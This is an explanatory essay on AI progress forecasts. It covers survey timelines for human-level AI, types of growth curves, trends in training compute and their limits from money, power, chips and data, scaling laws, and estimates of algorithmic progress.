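# Is AI progress exponential, and is human-level AI about twenty years away?

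## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people do by thinking, such as translating a text, writing a program or proving a theorem. Two claims about its future often appear together. One is that AI progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor over equal stretches of time. The other is that human-level AI, roughly a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, is about twenty years away. Surveys of researchers give a figure close to that. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the research group AI Impacts asked in December 2024 when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and that the pooled answer was 2042.

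Neither claim implies the other. Suppose today's best AI system scores 1 on some scale and a human-level system would score 1,000. A score that doubles every five years grows exponentially but takes about fifty years to reach 1,000, because that requires about ten doublings. A score that gains 200 points a year grows linearly and gets there in about five years. To predict when AI will reach human level, we need to know how fast the score is growing and how far it still has to go, and calling the growth "exponential" specifies neither.

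Published forecasts include both steady progress with an early date and accelerating progress with a late one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumed that progress would continue at its recent rate without speeding up further, and still forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" by the end of 2027. This is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than its human researchers, which falls short of human-level AI in every field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Of those who answered the question, 60% said that their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. The same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116.

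### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence on AI progress concerns language models, programs that read and write text and increasingly handle images and sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how these models are made. Developers start with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In pretraining, the network makes predictions about vast amounts of text and other data, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the connections to improve later predictions slightly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

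Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training software rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Sometimes the reward reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, a program can supply the reward by testing whether the answer is right.

A trained model can also do better by working longer on each question. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and more steps require more computation. Developers also add scaffolding, which is software that lets a model browse the web, keep notes and carry out a plan over many steps. A model equipped in this way is called an AI agent. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) names pretraining, reinforcement learning, computation at the time of use and agent scaffolding as the four drivers of recent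 progress. A model has no single level of ability, because its results depend on how long it may think and which tools it has, and this makes trend lines harder to draw.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. The result is usually the percentage of tasks solved. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of doctorate-level science questions.

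### What "AI progress" can mean

People use the phrase "AI progress" for at least three different quantities. The first is inputs, meaning the computing power, money and research effort that go into making models. The second is models' scores on tests. The third is effects on work, such as how much of a programmer's week a model can take over, or how many hospitals use one.

Inputs are the easiest to measure and have the clearest exponential record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is growing about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Scores need not grow exponentially as a result. According to the report, ten times more training compute tends to improve a model's performance by a predictable amount. If that amount were the same number of points each time, exponential growth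 in compute would raise scores in a straight line. A percentage score also cannot pass 100, so it must flatten eventually, however fast the underlying ability grows.

Effects on work depend on people and institutions as well as on models. Programmers took up AI coding assistants within one to four years of release. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training before hospitals use them widely, again according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. People also dispute whether tests track real work even inside the companies that build the models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the length of real research tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. If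 he is right, two people could truthfully report different rates of progress at the same company in the same year, because progress could be exponential on benchmarks and slower on real research tasks.

### Four kinds of growth

The table shows four kinds of growth with made-up numbers. In the formulas, y₀ is the starting value (here 1), t is the time in years, and T is the doubling time (here one year). The linear case adds a fixed amount, a, each year (here 1). In the superexponential case, p is any number above 1 (here 1.25). In the S-curve, K is the ceiling (here 20).

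| Growth | Formula | Year 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y₀ + a × t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential | y₀ × 2^(t/T) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Superexponential | y₀ × 2^((t/T)^p) | 1 | 2 | 5.2 | 15 | 50 | 178 | 671 |
| S-curve | K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/T)) | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 12.5 | 15.4 |

After one year the four curves are almost impossible to tell apart. The S-curve stays fairly close to the exponential for another year. Its yearly gains keep rising until it reaches half its ceiling, between years four and five, and then shrink. Measurements from the first two years alone would give little reason to expect a ceiling.

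History has examples of each kind of curve, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses several as analogues for how AI might progress by 2030. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, which is an S-curve. The computing power of chips grew exponentially, doubling roughly every two years for five decades. DNA sequencing improved superexponentially between 2000 and 2020, as one method replaced another.

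A superexponential growth curve can reach infinity at a definite date. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before it, the doublings take 1, 0.9, 0.81 years and so on, and the endless series adds up to only ten years. No physical quantity can become infinite, so a forecaster who uses such a curve has to assume that growth falls below it before then, and the forecast depends heavily on at what point that happens.

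### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

Two measurements are enough to calculate a doubling time. If a quantity is y₁ at time t₁ and y₂ at time t₂, then

T = (t₂ − t₁) × log 2 / log(y₂ / y₁)

The fraction y₂ / y₁ is the factor by which the quantity grew, and dividing its logarithm by log 2 gives the number of doublings. Training compute that grows fivefold in twelve months doubles 2.32 times, or once every 5.2 months on average.

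The formula gives a doubling time for any two rising points, whether or not the growth is exponential. Growth is exponential when every pair of points gives the same doubling time. In the table, the step from year 0 to year 1 gives a doubling time of about one year for all four rows. The step from year 5 to year 6 gives one year again for the exponential row, but 4.5 years for the linear row, 3.4 years for the S-curve and a little over six months for the superexponential row. Quoting a doubling time without its dates can therefore hide a slowdown or a speed-up.

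Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 2 to 4 or from 500 to 1,000. Exponential growth rises by one such step every doubling time, so it plots as a straight line. If T is the doubling time, taking the base-2 logarithm of y = y₀ × 2^(t/T) gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T. The line's slope is 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Superexponential growth bends upwards, linear growth bends downwards, and an S-curve starts out straight and then flattens. Real measurements are few and noisy, which makes these shapes hard to tell apart.

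Whether AI progress is exponential depends on which quantity is measured. If a score is the logarithm of some underlying quantity, exponential growth in that quantity raises the score by the same number of points each year, which is linear growth.

### What counts as human-level

Definitions of human-level AI also vary. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has collected rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks to outperforming every skilled person. Three definitions matter most for the forecasts.

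The narrowest kind of definition of human-level AI covers most remote intellectual work, the kind a person can do through a computer. In one version, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a system on the market must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Definitions with this narrow scope can still require a high level of performance, but the level varies a good deal. Müller and Bostrom's 2012 and 2013 poll of experts, whose wording appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), required only a machine that does most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Lifland and colleagues require AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can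 automate all white-collar work.

AI Impacts' surveys use a wider definition, "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so machines could meet the definition years before they are widely used.

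The widest definition is full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. It includes every physical job, such as surgery and truck driving. Logically, it is hardly more demanding than the every-task definition, since occupations are made of tasks and "every task" already includes physical ones. Respondents nevertheless treat it as far harder. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years between the two dates in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and a gap of 56 years in the latest round. They do not know why, but the order of the questions may matter, because respondents had to think about particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for all labour. The estimate of "about twenty years" comes from the question about tasks, not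 the one about occupations.

### Medians and conditions

A forecast of an uncertain date spreads probability over many years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening. The forecaster may well think the event is unlikely to happen in any single year, including the median year.

A group forecast combines the spreads of its members' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year at which the average passed 50%. The result may not match any respondent's own view. Quoting only that year also leaves out the width of the spread. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI under its definition, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse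 survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of the median, for example that surveyed experts give a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning they hold only if something else is true. The Forecasting Research Institute's expected date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel agrees it exists. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%, and their unconditional median would be several years later, in the second half of the 2050s.

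The most important condition on forecasts of near dates is that nobody slows development. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the every-task question to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines get longer if companies or governments pace or pause development. Turning such a forecast into an unconditional prediction therefore requires a judgement about politics. For example, if a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by some date without intervention and a 10% chance with it, and thinks intervention is as likely as not, the overall chance is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%.

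## Growth in training compute and what limits it

Researchers have tracked training compute more closely than any other input to AI. Companies rarely publish it, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways.

One way starts from the model. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and store what they learn in parameters, the adjustable strengths of their connections. For every token of training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Training compute is therefore roughly

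6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, floating-point operations (FLOP).

The other method multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips reach in practice. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4, its flagship model of March 2023, but unconfirmed reports describe 20,000 to 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If 22,500 of them ran for three months at 40% utilisation, they performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 30% utilisation, the total would be a quarter lower. Reinforcement learning makes both methods less reliable, because the model learns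 from vast numbers of its own attempts, which outsiders cannot count.

### How fast training compute grows

The most widely used growth rate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. In an earlier analysis covering 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of four to five times a year.

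Two of the group's own estimates allow a rough check. The group estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year, which is at the bottom of the interval. With only two models, though, the result depends heavily on the starting point, and if GPT-4 was above the trend when it was released, growth measured from it is too low.

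Grok 4's training run is still the largest that Epoch AI has been able to estimate. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes in a footnote that Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. No public estimate with a stated method appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so any claim that training compute grew fivefold in 2026 is an extrapolation. If training compute grew four to five times a year from Grok 4, the largest run would reach 3 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest data centre could complete such a run in about three months at 40% utilisation, but nobody outside the companies knows whether any of them has used a whole site for a single run.

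AI companies may have had better uses for their chips than larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting much of their compute into experiments that test training methods before a large run. Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, so rivals had little reason to copy its scale. The total computing power available to a company is easier to track than the size of its largest run, and it kept growing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, based on the company's own figures for electrical capacity, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. About half of the 2025 total went to serving customers.

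### Spending, better chips and longer runs

A company can increase training compute by spending more on hardware, getting more computation per dollar, or running its chips for longer. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of training frontier models rising 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rising 1.49-fold. Together, these would increase training compute 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth.

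Longer runs also cost more, so the 3.5-fold growth in spending already includes them. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the length of runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5-fold growth in spending on hardware, so the three factors are roughly 2.5 × 1.5 × 1.4, though they come from different periods. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of growth since 2018 found that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, their speed 1.41-fold and the length of runs 1.53-fold. Growth in spending seems to have sped up. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

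Epoch AI thinks training runs are unlikely to last much more than a year under current conditions, because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute falls from fivefold to between 3.3-fold and 3.6-fold, unless companies expand their hardware faster.

The performance of AI chip clusters has grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. In an April 2025 paper, Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI adds that their purchase cost doubled every 13 months. Training compute grew faster partly because companies trained models for longer and spread some runs, such as those for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, over several clusters.

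Construction has since sped up. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The table shows some record holders and the sites due to overtake them, with computing power given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Date | Site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
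| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| By November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,500,000 |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google Goodnight | 2,000,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

Growth from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would mean a doubling about every 11 months, compared with every seven months recently. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so a larger rival site that nobody has noticed is unlikely to open before 2028. Owners could, however, speed up or enlarge the sites they have.

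Most of the money comes from a few technology companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027.

### Twenty more years at this rate

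If training compute grew fivefold each year for twenty years, it would increase by a factor of 5²⁰, or about 10¹⁴. A training run that much larger than Grok 4's would use 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Even if chips performed a thousand times as many operations per joule as an H100 at full speed, the run would consume tens of thousands of times the energy humanity now uses in a year.

Spending would reach a limit sooner. The four companies' capital spending in 2026 is about $725 billion, roughly 77% more than in 2025. If it kept growing by 77% a year, it would exceed today's annual world output, around $120 trillion, in about nine years. Growth at the current rate must therefore end well within the popular forecast's twenty years to human-level AI. A shortage of money, electricity, chips or training data could end it.

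### Capital

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026, as The Decoder reported, that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, the five companies spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the cash their businesses generated. Only Microsoft generated enough cash to cover its spending.

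The others now depend on reserves and on investors, some of whom are losing patience. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Financial analysts expect spending to plateau a little later. The consensus forecast in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030.

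Growth could continue because customers want more than the companies can supply. Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and none of the 180 senior technology executives whom PYMNTS surveyed in mid-2026 planned to cut their AI budget. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, while its bill for compute and infrastructure roughly quadrupled to $8.95 billion. Investors are also still providing money. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and Meta is seeking $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

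Analysts' forecasts can be too low. The four largest spenders raised their own spending plans for 2026 from about $640 billion in January to over $720 billion by July. But outside money can only postpone the limit. A company that spends more than it earns has to persuade investors that AI revenue will catch up with its spending, and the amount it needs from them grows each year.

### Electricity

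AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. For training, the difficulty is getting enough of that power to one place. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Pilz and colleagues projected from their trends that by June 2030 the leading AI supercomputer would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need nine gigawatts, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. They expected power to be harder to obtain than the chips or the money.

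In August 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4. It expected power to be the first constraint and chip manufacturing the next. Training runs would reach that limit in the spring of 2029 if compute kept growing at its recent rate of fivefold a year, or at the end of 2030 if growth averaged threefold. People often cite this estimate as evidence that scaling can continue to 2030, but it also implies that growth will have to slow before then.

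Connections to the grid are already contentious. In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. Developers can partly avoid this problem by splitting a training run among sites in different regions or by building their own power stations. Anthropic has promised to add new generating capacity. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argued that growth in energy, hardware, investment and data could all continue to 2030, but it named a shortage of energy or chips among the most credible reasons why it might not. The speed of construction since then supports the view that growth can continue for the next year or two, but it is weaker evidence about 2029, when a single run might need several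 gigawatts.

### Chips and memory

Chip production is growing quickly, but by less than fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, though the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between chip generations. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of the AI chips Broadcom makes for Google doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

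The leading AI companies' compute has grown faster than the chip supply because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double by mid-2028 and pass 80% by the end of 2030. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Total capital spending would by then be at least a trillion dollars a year, and it would have to more than double annually to sustain fourfold growth. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

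Memory is also scarce. Only three companies supply most of the world's DRAM, the working memory that AI servers need in large amounts, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies say that limited supply gives these companies unprecedented power over prices, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). The article gives no date by which the shortage would cap training runs. For now, part of the rise in capital spending pays for higher memory prices and adds no computing power. High prices also give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, which would eventually ease the shortage.

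### Training data

In standard training, the ideal amount of data grows with the square root of compute, because developers enlarge the model and its training set together. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data each year. At Llama 3.1's ratio of training data to model size, a model trained with Grok 4's compute would need 57 trillion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need over 1,100 trillion.

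Companies do not publish how much usable data they have. If we assume a stock of 200 trillion tokens, a training run of about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use all of it. Training compute would reach that level in the first half of 2027 if it grew by a factor of four to five each year from Grok 4's level. Doubling the assumed stock would delay that date by less than a year.

Developers who run out of fresh text can keep training by using the same text more than once. If four passes over the data worked nearly as well as four times as much fresh text, compute could grow another 16-fold, which takes about 1.7 years at the current rate. Developers can also have models generate new data, or use reinforcement learning, which depends less on fresh text than on tasks whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI counts data among the inputs that can keep growing to 2030. A data shortage would probably reduce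 the gain from each additional unit of compute, which estimates of training compute don't measure.

### Growth from better hardware alone

If spending stops rising, as the analysts' consensus implies for the years after 2027, and runs stop getting longer, better chips would still increase training compute. If performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, compute would double every 1.7 years, and the fivefold increase that now takes one year would take four. That rate may overstate the long-run trend, because the improvement came mostly from the switch to a single new generation of Nvidia chips. At Epoch AI's historical rate of roughly 30% a year, a fivefold increase would take about six years.

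Growth at either rate is still exponential. Over twenty years, training compute would grow about 2,900-fold at the faster rate and 190-fold at the slower one, compared with 10¹⁴-fold if growth didn't slow. These figures leave out gains in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers achieve more with the same compute. If spending grew as fast as the big companies' cash flow, at 23% a year, training compute could grow about 1.8-fold a year, doubling roughly every 14 months.

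The slowdown would also be gradual, because new chips add to the old ones. Suppose purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending suddenly stops growing. If nobody retires any chips and performance per dollar keeps rising 1.49-fold a year, the total stock still grows by 89% in the first year, 70% in the second and 62% in the third, and growth then falls towards 49%.

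## What compute buys and how algorithms improve

How much AI models improve depends on how much each increase in training compute helps and how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result.

### The scaling law

While a language model trains, its developers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly it predicts text. For a single token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Developers average this over a large sample of text. In 2020 OpenAI ran a series of experiments, which CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes in its textbook. The loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and compute grew. Researchers call this regularity a scaling law and often write it as

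loss = E + A × C^(−a)

C is training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict with certainty what a person will write next. The rest, A × C^(−a), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and a sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

OpenAI's experiments gave an exponent a of about 0.05, so ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. If the reducible loss starts at 1.00, three tenfold increases bring it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. Each increase takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less.

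At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, compute would therefore lower the reducible loss by about 8% annually. Compute has to keep growing exponentially to sustain even that steady percentage reduction. A developer that increased its training compute by only 10% in a year would cut the reducible loss by 0.5%.

These figures depend heavily on the exponent a. If a were 0.15, ten times the compute would remove 29% of the reducible loss instead of 11%, and halving that loss would take about a hundred times the compute instead of a million times.

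### Small falls in loss, large gains on tasks

An 11% cut in loss can reflect a much larger improvement on hard tokens, because loss is an average over all tokens and most are easy. Any competent model can finish the phrase "as a matter of", for example. Suppose that one token in fifty depends on following an argument correctly, and that a larger model improves only on those. If the average loss falls by 0.01, the loss on the hard tokens falls by 0.5, which multiplies the probability of getting each one right by e^0.5, or 1.65. If that probability was 50%, it rises to 82%, and the chance of getting five such steps right in a row rises from 3% to 38%.

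The numbers are invented, and we could just as easily construct the opposite case, where the improvement falls on tokens that matter to no task and test scores barely change. A scaling law predicts the average loss, and the average gives little information about which abilities will improve or when.

### Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on risks from AI, thinks people have misread the scaling laws. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, he says OpenAI's 2020 charts give a deceptive impression of steady progress towards very low error. Both axes are logarithmic, so a gently falling straight line can hide an enormous increase in compute. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that each halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, which is what the formula gives for a = 0.05. He said AI companies have managed this once,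 and a second halving would take another millionfold increase. He doubts that a third would ever be possible.

Limits on compute growth strengthen this argument. At a = 0.05, even the 400-fold increase in compute over Grok 4 that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would cut the reducible loss by only 26%.

Ord's arithmetic is right for that exponent, but whether the returns are poor also depends on how valuable a halving is. The first was very valuable, since a millionfold increase in compute is roughly the step from OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, to GPT-4. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) interprets C as "logical compute", the work a model requires in the abstract, rather than the physical resources used to do it. On this reading, diminishing returns mean a growing practical burden, part of which developers can offset by doing the same work more efficiently.

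### The cost of reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Ord makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning and about letting models think for longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes his reasoning and responds to it. He argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. The user then has to pay for those outputs each time to get the benefit, whereas a company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers.

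He also thinks that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, an early reasoning model, showing its results on a school mathematics competition. About 100 times more thinking per question raised the score from around 20% to around 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking would take two 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

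Epoch AI agrees that longer thinking is often the more efficient way to solve a problem, and that reinforcement learning enables new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis and the charts contain few points. In a separate study at much smaller scales, one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another. The 10,000-fold figure is very sensitive to such differences, and would fall to 100-fold if better methods doubled the slope that Ord measured.

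Epoch AI's other objection is that high costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If it fell tenfold each year, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

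This estimate may be too optimistic for general work. Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's answers. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models do better on benchmarks than their overall ability would suggest. There may also be a size below which no model can be a good general agent.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has examined whether models now succeed on longer tasks only because far more money is spent on running them. It compared the cost of AI work with the cost of paying people to do it. AI cost much less, even on tasks of the length that models complete 80% of the time, and among successful tasks the ratio of AI cost to human cost did not rise with length. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a longer task normally requires more computation,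 just as it takes a person more hours. Spending ever more on the same task would be hard to sustain, but Redwood Research thinks that most recent progress came from other sources.

Expensive inference could even be worth its price at the frontier. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* describes a hypothetical $100,000 query that solves an open research problem where a $100 query would fail, though it leaves open whether such thresholds exist. Ord has good evidence that the best results at any given time are expensive, but the evidence that they stay expensive is much weaker.

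### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed, algorithmic progress is 3× a year. The scaling law can include it:

loss = E + A × (g^t × C)^(−a)

Reaching the same loss requires the same value of g^t × C, where g is annual algorithmic progress, t is the number of years since a base year and C is compute. The compute required therefore falls by a factor of g every year. The gain can come from better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it software progress instead.

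One way to estimate g is to choose a level of performance, plot the training compute of the models that reach it against their release dates, and measure how fast the compute needed falls. Another is to fit an equation like the one above to many models at once. Both methods require each model's training compute, performance and release date.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, released in 2020, but scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Results from other GPT models suggest how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same score. By that estimate, the compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, on average, between the two releases.

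Broader studies disagree by much more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used a dataset of 230 models, 103 of them transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put models on a common scale built from many benchmarks. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, fitted a line through the models that reached each level with the least compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) relied on small training experiments instead of published models.

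| Study | What it measured | Annual gain | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments, extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP | 2.2× | Not comparable |

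The uncertainty ranges come from Epoch AI's survey of the estimates. The range for MIRI is around an overall best guess of 20×. Ho and colleagues also tried other methods, which gave central estimates of 10× and 20×.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the 3× figure covers pretraining up to 2023, whereas MIRI's covers later models and includes gains from training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning.

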